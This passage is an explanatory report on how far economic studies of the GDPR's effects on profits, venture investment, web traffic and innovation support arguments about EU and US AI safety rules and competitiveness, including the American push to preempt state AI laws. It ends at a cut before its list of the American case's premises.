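# How far evidence on digital regulation supports claims about AI safety rules and competitiveness

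## The GDPR, the new AI rules and why they are compared

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. EU legislators adopted it in 2016, and it has applied since 25 May 2018. Because it took effect across the EU on a single day, economists could compare firms, apps and investment before and after that date, and inside and outside Europe. There is no comparable evidence for laws written for artificial intelligence (AI). The oldest parts of the EU's AI law have applied only since February 2025, and some of its most disputed duties do not apply yet. People debating whether AI rules will damage an economy therefore turn to the GDPR as the nearest large precedent.

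### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR applies to companies, public bodies and charities of any size, including those outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour. An organisation needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract with them, or a "legitimate interest" that the person's own interests do not outweigh. It must tell people what it collects, give them a copy on request, correct errors and in many cases delete the data. It has 72 hours to notify the regulator of most data breaches. For the most serious violations, national data protection authorities can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

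Much of this was already law before the GDPR. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025), an overview first published in 2019, describes the GDPR as a refinement of a 1995 directive that few companies obeyed because breaking it cost so little. In 2017 the French regulator fined Facebook €150,000, the maximum it could impose, for tracking users. The main change in May 2018 was the penalty for ignoring the rules. A study that compares the months before and after therefore measures how firms responded to a sudden rise in enforcement risk for duties that had existed on paper for two decades.

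Hoofnagle and colleagues also note that a company that passes personal data to a supplier must vet that supplier and bind it by contract, so small vendors faced GDPR demands from their customers long before any regulator contacted them. Companies that deal directly with consumers gained an advantage over the advertising and data firms that operate between websites and their visitors. Both effects come from rules about who may pass data to whom, so an AI law without such rules would not necessarily have the same effects.

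The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. They were still under negotiation in the summer of 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

### The AI Act's high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its other requirements to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, regardless of the size of the model or the company. One list covers sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and the courts. The class also includes AI used as a safety component in a regulated product such as a medical device. The rules therefore cover software for ranking job applicants whether a ten-person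 startup or a multinational sells it.

Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), a provider must set up risk management and data governance, document the system, arrange for human oversight and monitor performance after sale. It must also put the system through a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements that some providers may carry out themselves and others must buy from an approved body. Firms that only use a high-risk system have lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions and assigning someone to oversee it. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

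None of these duties applies yet, so any statement about their effect on firms is a forecast. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start to 2 December 2027 for the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

### Frontier safety rules

A frontier safety rule is a legal duty aimed at severe harm from the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Legislators identify these models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Few companies worldwide can afford enough compute to train a model that qualifies.

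Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, inform the firms that build on it and adopt a policy on copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks it poses, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such risk once training compute passes 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold too. The duties have applied since August 2025, with a voluntary code of practice to help providers show that they comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The scope of the duty to report incidents is less clear. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) argues that it depends on a single definition, and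 gives the example of an incident in May 2026 that OpenAI did not report.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first US state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Their developers must publish a short transparency report with each release and notify the state of a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

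The heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Roughly every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

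Under SB 53, a developer writes its own framework, and the state can penalise it up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish the framework, misdescribing it or departing from it. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and only developers above the revenue line are subject to it. The law sets no limit on a model's risk and requires neither a licence nor an outside audit.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed, with the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and nearly all of its definitions. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the New York law differs by giving developers 72 hours to report an incident, letting a state regulator write further rules, and requiring large developers to file a statement of ownership and share the cost of supervision. It also leaves out protection for whistleblowers. Penalties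 reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that an earlier version set them at $10 million and $30 million.

The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027, and as of December 2026 companies are still preparing. Registration opened on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported that the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law a week later. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) records that Illinois has joined California and New York with a law of its own. That law requires third-party evaluation, which California and New York both dropped from theirs, according to the think tank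 CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026). The Trump administration wants a federal law that would override state rules like these, which is known as preemption.

GDPR fines can be much larger than the penalties in American state AI laws. California's SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest that the law's heavier duties reach, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue, while a GDPR fine at the 4% rate would be $20 million. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the GDPR fine would be $400 million and California's cap would still be $1 million. Penalties for several violations can add up, but the evidence on how firms respond to the threat of GDPR fines comes from firms facing much larger penalties than American state laws now allow.

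### How the rules differ

| | GDPR | AI Act high-risk duties | Frontier safety rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Almost any organisation that handles personal data of people in the EU | Firms of any size that sell or use AI in listed areas or regulated products | Developers above 10^25 operations (EU) or 10^26 (California, New York); the heavier state duties start at $500 million in revenue |
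| Kind of cost | Legal work, audits and records, plus income lost where a use of data becomes unlawful | Documentation, testing and conformity assessment for each system | Model evaluations, published frameworks, security and incident reports |
| Market structure | Very many firms in every sector, with a few dominant platforms in online advertising | Many separate product markets, with startups beside established suppliers | A handful of developers that already spend heavily on training |
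| Harm addressed | Misuse of data and loss of privacy, frequent and spread over many people | Unsafe products and unfair decisions about individuals | Rare and very large harm, such as mass casualties or loss of control over a model |

The EU and American state rules in the last column differ in scope. The EU sets no revenue threshold, so a small company that trained a large enough model would face the full set of duties. It also defines systemic risk more broadly, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

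All three kinds of rule involve fixed costs, which do not grow with a firm's output. A €100,000 legal review takes 10% of the revenue of a firm that earns €1 million, but 0.001% for a firm that earns €10 billion. If a law covers firms of every size, these costs burden small firms most. A revenue threshold spares the firms below it, though it may create a problem for firms about to cross it.

### External validity

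Whether results on the GDPR apply to AI rules depends on their external validity, the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. This is separate from internal validity, which is whether a study got the answer right in its own setting. Even if researchers proved that the GDPR cut the number of new apps in 2018, the result could be a poor guide to how an incident-reporting duty affects a company that trains frontier models.

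A finding about the GDPR is most likely to hold for an AI rule when the mechanism behind it is also present there. If the GDPR discouraged new firms because they could not afford the paperwork, a similar effect from the high-risk duties would not be surprising, since they also reach small firms and require paperwork. The RAISE Act's heavier duties would be much less likely to have that effect, because they exempt companies with less than $500 million in revenue. If the GDPR instead did harm by making personal data, a valuable input, harder to use, then the number of small firms covered matters less than whether an AI rule restricts something developers need.

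If evidence about the GDPR has low external validity for AI rules, the effect of those rules is unknown and could be larger than the GDPR's. AI developers that use personal data must also obey the GDPR itself, so evidence about that burden applies to them directly.

### Three claims that are often merged

People arguing about regulation easily move from the claim that a rule costs money to the claim that it reduces innovation, and then to the claim that it makes the country fall behind. The European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) contains examples of all three claims, which rest on different kinds of evidence.

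The Commission estimated that its proposed changes to the AI Act would save up to €429.5 million a year in administrative costs, more than half of it from relaxing a duty to ensure that staff understand AI. One can check this cost estimate by counting hours and invoices, although even that is hard. The Commission has since acknowledged that several of its original estimates for the Act may have been too low. The savings estimate does not show which products firms would have built with the money.

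Showing that a rule reduces innovation requires an estimate of what firms would have produced without it. Compliance costs alone don't show this, because a profitable company may absorb them and launch the same products. A rule that requires hardly any paperwork can still reduce innovation if it ends a line of business by banning a lucrative use of data. Among the scholars Niestadt cites, some fear that the AI Act's compliance duties will slow innovation, while Karin Väyrynen and colleagues argue that the legal clarity it brings could let firms innovate with more confidence.

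The claim about falling behind is relative. In his report on European competitiveness, which Niestadt quotes, Mario Draghi warns that excessive burdens "can hinder the competitiveness of EU companies compared to other blocs". To test this, researchers must compare firms by where they are based and separate the rule's effect from other differences between countries, such as access to capital. A count of products on sale in Europe cannot test the claim, because the GDPR and the AI Act also bind foreign companies that sell there. A fall in the number of new apps on European phones could reflect losses among American developers as much as European ones.

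## What economists found when they measured the GDPR

The French data protection authority, CNIL (2025), notes that the European Commission's 2012 impact assessment for the GDPR focused on the cost of having different rules in each member state and on cutting reporting duties. Since 2018, economists have looked mainly for losses in profits, investment, web traffic and new products. They cannot observe how European firms would have fared without the law, so most estimate it with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group subject to a rule with the change in a similar group that is not.

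### How the comparison works

Suppose developers release 100 new apps a month in the EU before the GDPR and 70 afterwards, while the American figure falls from 100 to 90. Part of the European fall of 30 probably has other causes, because releases also fell in the United States. Subtracting the American fall of 10 leaves an estimated effect of 20 fewer apps a month.

This estimate is correct only if the GDPR had no effect on the American figure and the two figures would have moved in parallel without it. If the law caused 5 of the 10 lost American apps, because American developers also sell in Europe, then only 5 would have disappeared anyway. Europe would have ended at 95 without the law, so the true effect is 25 and the estimate of 20 is too small.

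The comparison can also overstate the effect. Suppose an unrelated investment boom in the United States held American releases at 90 when they would otherwise have fallen to 80. Europe had no such boom, so its releases would have fallen to 80 even without the GDPR. The true effect is then 10, half the estimate.

Researchers can't directly check whether the two groups would have stayed parallel without the law, so they check whether the groups moved together in the years before it. They often use a placebo test, in which they pretend the law began in, say, 2014. If they find an "effect" in a year when nothing happened, something other than the law is probably driving the result.

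### Why the GDPR is hard to measure

Garrett Johnson's *Economic research on privacy regulation* (2023) reviews the first five years of economic research on the GDPR, including several of his own studies. He identifies three obstacles to this research: the lack of a clean control group, uneven compliance and enforcement, and the law's effect on the data researchers use.

A clean control group is hard to find because the GDPR covers about 30 countries at once. Any other shock that hit Europe after May 2018 would look like an effect of the law. Firms outside Europe changed too, because the law binds those that serve Europeans and some multinationals applied their new privacy practices worldwide. The starting date is also unclear, because a company that did its compliance work in 2017 bore part of the cost before May 2018, which makes the measured effect smaller.

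Researchers have found partial ways around this. One team compared European travel websites with sites elsewhere in the northern hemisphere, where people take holidays in the same months. A web traffic study that Johnson co-wrote compared websites with themselves a year earlier. Other studies rank firms by how much they depend on data or on European customers, and check whether the more exposed firms lost more.

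In surveys, most firms admitted that they did not yet comply with the GDPR when it took effect. Regulators repeatedly criticised the online advertising industry but did not fine it until the end of 2020. Several studies found that websites dropped many outside tracking and advertising vendors in May 2018 but were using as many as before within months. Results from that period therefore reflect only partial compliance by many firms, and stricter enforcement might have cost them more.

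Four of the studies Johnson reviews found larger effects in countries where businesses considered the national data protection regulator strict. A recession or currency shock would be unlikely to produce this pattern, which makes it more credible that the GDPR caused the changes. However, all four studies relied on an old measure of strictness, from a survey the Commission published in 2008.

The remaining obstacle is that the GDPR removes people from the data. If a visitor refuses consent to tracking, the website's analytics software may no longer record the visit, so recorded traffic can fall even if just as many people come. Company accounts and records of investment deals don't have this problem, which is one reason to look at them first.

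### Profits and sales

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022), estimated that the GDPR reduced profits by 8% and sales by 2%, the most quoted figures for its cost to business. It used a commercial database of company accounts covering 698,124 firms with patents, in 61 countries, from 2011 to 2020.

The authors calculated what share of its output each industry in each country sold to the EU in 2010, rather than sorting firms into covered and uncovered. They then tested whether profits fell more from 2018 in industries with a higher share. The effects varied widely around the averages of 8% and 2%. Profits at small technology companies fell by almost twice the average percentage, while the authors found no statistically significant fall at large ones.

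An industry that sells heavily to Europe suffers from anything that goes wrong there, so this design could pick up the effects of other European problems as well as those of the GDPR. Chen and colleagues tested for this by allowing for trends specific to European industries. The fall in profits remained, but the fall in sales was no longer statistically significant.

The published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024), instead found no significant effect on profits or sales across all industries combined. It excluded European companies, added a control for EU demand, and counted only sales to households, because business-to-business trade involves less personal data. This left 276,638 firms in 31 countries.

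They did find an effect when they measured exposure through information and communication technology alone. Profits were 2.1% lower where that exposure was one standard deviation higher, and sales did not change. Wage bills rose, and so did "extra" expenses outside the normal running of the business, but operating expenses did not. They take this to mean that the GDPR hurt firms through one-off compliance costs and did not drive customers away. When they moved the assumed start of the law to 2019, the effect on profits was no longer significant, which fits that reading. But they had only about half as many observations for 2019 as for earlier years, so this is weak evidence that the cost had ended. They do not necessarily interpret the link as causal.

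Two of the three economists who produced the 8% figure have since replaced it with a much smaller one. The smaller result has some independent support from Koski and Valmari (2020), whose work Johnson summarises. They compared nearly 267,000 European and American firms between 2014 and 2018, and also found no significant effect on profit margins overall, but a fall of 1.9% in data-intensive sectors such as banking and communications.

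The evidence that firms spent money on compliance is much stronger. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, a trade body, estimated in 2017 that the Fortune Global 500 companies would spend $7.8 billion preparing for the law. By 2023 it put the average European organisation's privacy budget at €1.1 million. These are survey figures, and organisations that join a privacy association may well spend more than most. One accounting study found that the GDPR also improved the quality of firms' internal information, but concluded that the burden outweighed this benefit.

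### Venture deals

Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. According to Johnson, they found that the number of European deals fell by 26% relative to American ones after May 2018. The fall was largest for early-stage companies, those that work with data and those that sell to consumers. In related work, Jia, Jin and Wagman found that foreign investors pulled back more than local ones.

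*Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026), a critical review of this research, points out that European venture investment kept growing until 2021. The research found that it grew more slowly than it would have if it had followed the American trend.

This makes the result sensitive to what happened in America. If the GDPR led investors to move money from Europe to America, the comparison counts that money twice, once as a European loss and once as an American gain. American investment in AI also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020, while European investment in AI stagnated. Losses were concentrated among young, data-driven companies, as one would expect from the GDPR, but an American AI boom could produce a similar pattern. The larger effects in countries with strict regulators are better evidence for the law's role, because an American boom does not explain them.

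### Web traffic

Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2023) used data from Adobe Analytics, software that websites use to count visits and sales. They found that recorded page views and online revenue from EU users fell by about 12% after the GDPR took effect.

A fall from 100 recorded visits to 88 could mean that 12 people stopped coming, that all 100 still came but 12 refused to let the software record them, or, most likely, a mixture of the two. The authors tried to put limits on each part and concluded that real traffic and revenue fell by at least about 0.5%, because the law made marketing less effective. Visits that began with a click on an email or a display advert fell more than visits from people who went straight to the site, which suggests that losing those ways of reaching customers had some effect apart from the refusals.

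The gap between 0.5% and 12% is wide, and other studies do not narrow it much. Johnson lists one that found 5% to 10% fewer visits, one that found 15% fewer in 2019, and one that found European traffic roughly stable. He warns that it is unclear how the companies that supplied these studies' data treated visitors who refused consent. Some of the larger estimates may therefore count people as lost visitors when they still visited but refused consent.

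### Mixed evidence on innovation

Some researchers looked for damage from the GDPR and found none. Zhuo and colleagues (2021) found no change in Europe in the connections between the networks that make up the internet. Lefrere and colleagues (2022) found that European news and media sites published as much new content as before. Frey and Presidente found no effect on the total number of patents, although firms that bought technology from EU suppliers filed more privacy-related patents.

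Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2022) ran an experiment, which avoids the problem of finding a control country. They worked with a large European telecommunications company that had to ask its customers for consent again. The company emailed one group immediately and another later. Asking raised the share of customers who agreed to some data collection from 57% to 72%, and the company then earned more from the customers it had asked. But fewer than 5% agreed to share their location or to let the company pass their data to others. The customers already knew this company, so the result is weak evidence about startups that depend on buying data from others.

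The most detailed evidence on innovation comes from Germany. In a survey of firms by the research institute ZEW, 35% said the GDPR had complicated their innovation work, under 5% said it had helped, and 40% said it had made no difference. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022) then examined what the firms had sold. They found no fall in total innovation, at least until 2020. However, sales of "incremental" innovations, which are new to the firm but not to the market, rose by 1.8%, while sales of "radical" ones, which are new to the market, fell by 0.9%.

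Blind and his colleagues suggest that the GDPR forced firms to reorganise their data, and that this helped them find ways to improve existing products. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms may have rebuilt old products to comply with the law and then reported them as innovations, although customers gained little. In support, they note that incremental sales also rose at firms that complained the GDPR was holding them back.

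Bitkom, a German digital industry association, has published far more alarming numbers. In 2019, 14% of the companies it surveyed blamed the GDPR for innovation projects that had failed or never started. In every annual survey since 2020, at least 56% have done so. Martin and von Grafenstein think the effects may have taken time to appear. Such a steep rise within a year might also reflect a change in who answered or how they understood the question. The answers also don't show how valuable the abandoned projects were.

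The evidence on AI itself is thin and mixed. In 2024, 24% of firms in Germany's information economy told ZEW that the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI, up from 13% in 2020. In a separate study of patents up to 2021, Frey and Presidente found that European firms moved slightly towards AI methods that need less data, while their total AI patenting fell by 1.1%. But Cao and Kretschmer (2025) found that large American financial companies with more European business invested more in AI, apparently because the GDPR had already made them organise their data. They studied only 11 companies, all of them rich and free to develop their AI under American rules.

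### What the critical reviews conclude

Martin, who studies innovation policy, and von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, expected to find that the GDPR had little effect on innovation. They concluded instead that it does significant harm, even though they reject several papers that critics of the law often cite.

Yom-Tov and Ofran (2022) argued that the GDPR drove clinical trials out of Europe. They fitted a straight line to the number of trials registered between 2011 and May 2018, extended it to July 2021, and treated the shortfall from that line as an effect of privacy law. Martin and von Grafenstein object that the study did not control for the Covid pandemic, which began during the extended period. The study also grouped EU countries with countries outside the EU whose privacy laws the EU recognises as adequate. The number of trials fell in those countries but only levelled off in the EU,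 which is hard to explain if the GDPR was the cause.

They also doubt that the GDPR caused the mass disappearance of apps reported in a well-known study, because Google was removing low-quality apps from its store at the time. They do not accept another study's estimate, based on firms' use of cloud computing, that the law raised the cost of data by 20%. The largest falls in that study were among manufacturers, which have less reason than software or service firms to depend on personal data.

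Without these papers, their conclusion depends on the German surveys, the venture studies, the shift away from radical innovation and the experience of medical researchers. A Scandinavian research consortium, for example, reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project. Such accounts show that the problem is real for some people, but not how common it is or whether the GDPR itself is responsible. A study of medical registry research in Finland found no harm from the GDPR, but did find harm from a later national law on health data.

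Martin and von Grafenstein acknowledge that the measured effects are usually small and that most estimates stop around 2021. Their case for significant harm therefore depends on the losses lasting and adding up over the years. This is plausible, but their main evidence is the Bitkom surveys. They disagree on a remedy. Martin wants the law to restrict the use of data much less, while von Grafenstein thinks its wording is already flexible and blames legal uncertainty and an over-cautious compliance culture.

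Decarolis and Firullo (2025) reach a more cautious conclusion in *Unlocking growth*. Amazon, which has received one of the largest GDPR fines, paid for the report. They find substantial and uneven costs but decline to judge whether the law was worth having, because hardly anyone has measured the benefits to users. They advise against fully rewriting the law, which would create new costs and uncertainty.

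Their own contribution is interviews with six experts, most of them lawyers or executives at technology companies. Several said that continuing to interpret the law was a heavier burden than changing their computer systems. One said their large company launches many consumer products in the United States first because of regulatory risk in Europe. Another said that almost no startups at a typical trade fair fully comply. If that is right, some small firms avoided the costs that studies attribute to them, but risked being fined later. Six interviews are too few to show how common any of this is.

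The report is less reliable on the statistics. It attributes the falls of 8% in profits and 2% in sales to Frey and Presidente, whose article no longer contains them. It also reports falls of 11.7% in web traffic and 13.3% in online revenue without explaining that these are falls in what Adobe recorded. Readers who know the research only through such summaries will think the losses were larger and more certain than the studies found.

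Economists as a group are less sure. The Clark Center's *Is GDPR Working?* reports a poll of its panel of European economists, weighted by each respondent's confidence. Nearly all (96%) agreed that the privacy risk from digital platforms justifies giving consumers some default control over their data. They split on whether the GDPR had been largely ineffective at protecting consumers, with 34% agreeing, 29% disagreeing and 37% uncertain.

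In the last question, the Clark Center asked the panel whether EU data rules "have imposed substantial costs on European businesses, slowing innovation and growth", and 44% agreed, 21% disagreed and 34% were uncertain. The statement combines a claim about costs with a claim about innovation and growth, and some respondents accepted the first but doubted the second. The poll is also not independent of the studies above, since one panellist explained his answer by citing a 2022 literature summary, evidently an earlier version of Johnson's review.

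### How firm the findings are

The table ranks the main findings from the best supported to the weakest.

| Finding | Evidence | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost firms money, and usually weighed more on small and data-dependent ones | Many studies and surveys using different data, which Johnson reviews | The size of the burden varies widely between studies |
| Websites dropped many outside vendors in May 2018, then largely returned to the old numbers | Several studies by separate teams | Covers a period of weak enforcement |
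| Profits or margins fell by about 2% in technology and data-intensive sectors, with no significant fall overall | Two studies of company accounts, including Frey and Presidente | Very little data after 2018, and no firm claim of causation |
| Venture deals fell by about a quarter relative to the United States | Several papers by one team | First years only, and sensitive to the American AI boom |
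| Innovation became less radical, with no fall in the total | One German survey | Ends in 2020, and the effect is small |
| Real web traffic and online revenue fell by at least 0.5% | One dataset, from Adobe | First months only, and the true fall could be much larger |
| The harm to innovation has grown since 2020 | German opinion surveys | No measure of what firms actually produced |
| Average profits fell by 8% | One working paper | The published version does not repeat it |

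Almost every measured effect in the table comes from the first three years of the GDPR, which is now more than eight years old. The company accounts contain hints that most of the cost was a one-off adjustment, in which case these estimates overstate the law's lasting effect. But Martin and von Grafenstein fear that abandoned projects and missing startups build up over time, in which case the estimates understate it.

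## The American case: Europe as a warning against AI regulation

American opponents of AI regulation argue that Europe regulated digital technology early and heavily, and lost ground to the United States as a result. The GDPR is their usual example. Many of them also want Congress to override state AI laws, which requires a separate argument about the cost of having many different laws.

### The argument in its holders' terms

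Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst at the free-market R Street Institute, has made one of the fullest versions of the case. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) urged a House working group to treat AI as Congress and the Clinton administration treated the internet in the 1990s. They let companies build online services rather than first trying to solve every imagined problem. American firms came to lead almost every part of the online market, and by 2022 the digital economy made up 10% of US GDP.

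Thierer argues that early rules hurt small firms most. State AI bills use terms such as "consequential decisions" and "reasonable care" but define them inconsistently, so developers must pay lawyers and wait for officials to interpret them. A large company can afford this, but a startup may decide not to enter the market, which leaves established companies with fewer challengers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also counts as losses the products that rules discouraged someone from developing, which are easy to overlook because customers never see them.

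The argument also concerns competition with China. Thierer quotes Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, who said the United States must not "regulate like Europe or California regulates" if it wants to stay competitive. He also quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said that putting the government in charge of AI innovation would almost ensure that America loses the race. On this view, a country that drives away its AI companies loses military and diplomatic strength as well as income.

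Under Thierer's proposal, laws on unfair business practices, civil rights and product recalls would still apply to harm from AI, and legislators would use the delay to learn which problems those laws miss. Waiting does little lasting harm if existing law can repair most of the damage that occurs in the meantime, but the argument is weaker for harms too large to repair.

### Vance's speech and the AI Action Plan

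In a speech in Paris on 11 February 2025 (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*), Vice President JD Vance credited America's lead in AI to an "open regulatory environment" and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He complained about the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online content, and about the GDPR. He said the GDPR left smaller firms facing "endless legal compliance costs" or the risk of massive fines, and that some had blocked users in the EU.

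Vance cited no study for these claims. Research partly supports the first, since compliance usually burdened small firms more, but "endless" is doubtful because there are hints in company accounts that much of the cost was one-off. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from Thierer's organisation, the R Street Institute, described the speech more broadly as a full rejection of European-style precautionary regulation. In comments two months later, Thierer credited Vance with observing that Europe's approach had "decimated" its digital technology sector. Evidence of compliance costs and blocked users is much too weak to support that description.

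In *GDPR & European Innovation Culture*, Thierer (2024) summarised academic studies to support his view that there is "no doubt" European competitiveness is suffering and that excessive regulation plays "a fairly significant role". An older list of studies on a policy blog, Technology Liberation Front (2022), begins with a 2020 article by Geradin, Karanikioti and Katsifis, who argued that the GDPR ended up favouring large platforms in online advertising. The blog also includes a comparison of market values, in which the United States has 66% of the world's platform economy and Europe 3%.

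That comparison is weak evidence about the GDPR, because Google, Amazon and Facebook were already dominant when the law took effect. The studies are better evidence. Martin and von Grafenstein also concluded that, on balance, the GDPR has a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, although they found serious flaws in some of the better-known papers. Their review supports Thierer's view that the effect is negative more than it supports his certainty about it.

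In July 2025 the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (White House, 2025), which Vance had announced in Paris. The plan quotes his warning that restricting AI would unfairly benefit incumbents and paralyse a promising technology, but leaves out his remarks on the GDPR. It does not mention Europe or any European law. Its 30 footnotes refer to executive orders, statutes, agency documents and Vance's speech, and none refers to a study of how regulation affects innovation.

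The plan describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It directs federal officials to ask businesses which rules hinder AI, to revise or repeal such rules, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission began under President Biden. It is more cautious about state laws. Agencies should limit the AI-related funding that goes to states whose rules might make the money less effective, but the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation. The plan does not define a prudent law, and it does not ask Congress to override state laws.

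The White House supports some binding rules in its AI plan. It wants federally funded research institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers, and it wants this enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It also wants stricter export controls on chipmaking equipment. It attributes the slow adoption of AI in hospitals and other large organisations to complex regulation, but also to distrust and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. This reasoning implies that some rules could speed adoption.

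### The attempts to override state laws

Thierer had asked Congress to override state AI laws or, if it could not agree on how, to suspend new AI rules for a "learning period". He counted more than 900 AI bills across the country by the end of March 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024. At a minimum, he wanted to stop states from regulating frontier models. He also objected to laws against algorithmic discrimination, such as Colorado's, which he described as modelled on European technology regulation. He named no study of the GDPR in the text of his comments.

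In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The trade publication Construction Dive reported that the Senate removed the moratorium in July, after Senator Ted Cruz failed to advance a compromise. Republican lawmakers tried again that autumn, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

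On 11 December 2025, President Trump bypassed Congress with an executive order, the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that state regulation creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that is especially hard on startups. He also objected that some state laws force ideological bias into models or regulate business beyond the state's borders. He created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. He also told officials to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws but spare those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The order does not mention Europe or cite any study.

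By June 2026, states were increasingly legislating on AI despite Trump's warnings, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption move since the order, arguing that no president or agency can erase state AI laws.

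On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but still let states regulate how the models are used, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Unlike the moratorium, it would replace those state laws with a federal rule. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

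According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* (2026), the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and require large developers to hire licensed private auditors. It would also override a separate California law, AB 2013, which makes developers of any size publish summaries of their training data. Trahan's office makes the small-firm argument against AB 2013, which does cover small firms, objecting that it burdens startups and open-source developers.

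The sponsors' main arguments were uniformity, safety and American leadership. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) lists uniformity among the reasons they gave in a joint newspaper article. Neither Trahan's Q&A nor the statements Roll Call quotes mention Europe.

Safety groups opposed the override. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a ceiling. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that developers keep changing a model after release, so it is unclear where development ends and use begins. Courts might have to decide case by case which state laws survive.

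By September 2026, Cruz was negotiating a bipartisan AI safety bill with Senators Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, according to a news report summarised in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress, which they will control from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects members to want heavier regulation but points out that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. He hopes for a modest federal law. As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted neither a moratorium nor a federal standard.

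### Which premises the GDPR studies support

The official documents rely on claims about red tape and the patchwork, but think tanks and business groups cite research on the GDPR. AEI, a conservative think tank, blames the GDPR for a 47.2% fall in the rate of new apps for Google's store in Europe, although Martin and von Grafenstein doubt that the law caused the best-known losses of apps. *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation*, which Leroe-Munoz wrote for a Californian business group, presents the research on AI as having a simple result, but the few studies of the GDPR's effect on AI have mixed results.

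The American case has six premises, and the GDPR studies bear on them unevenly:

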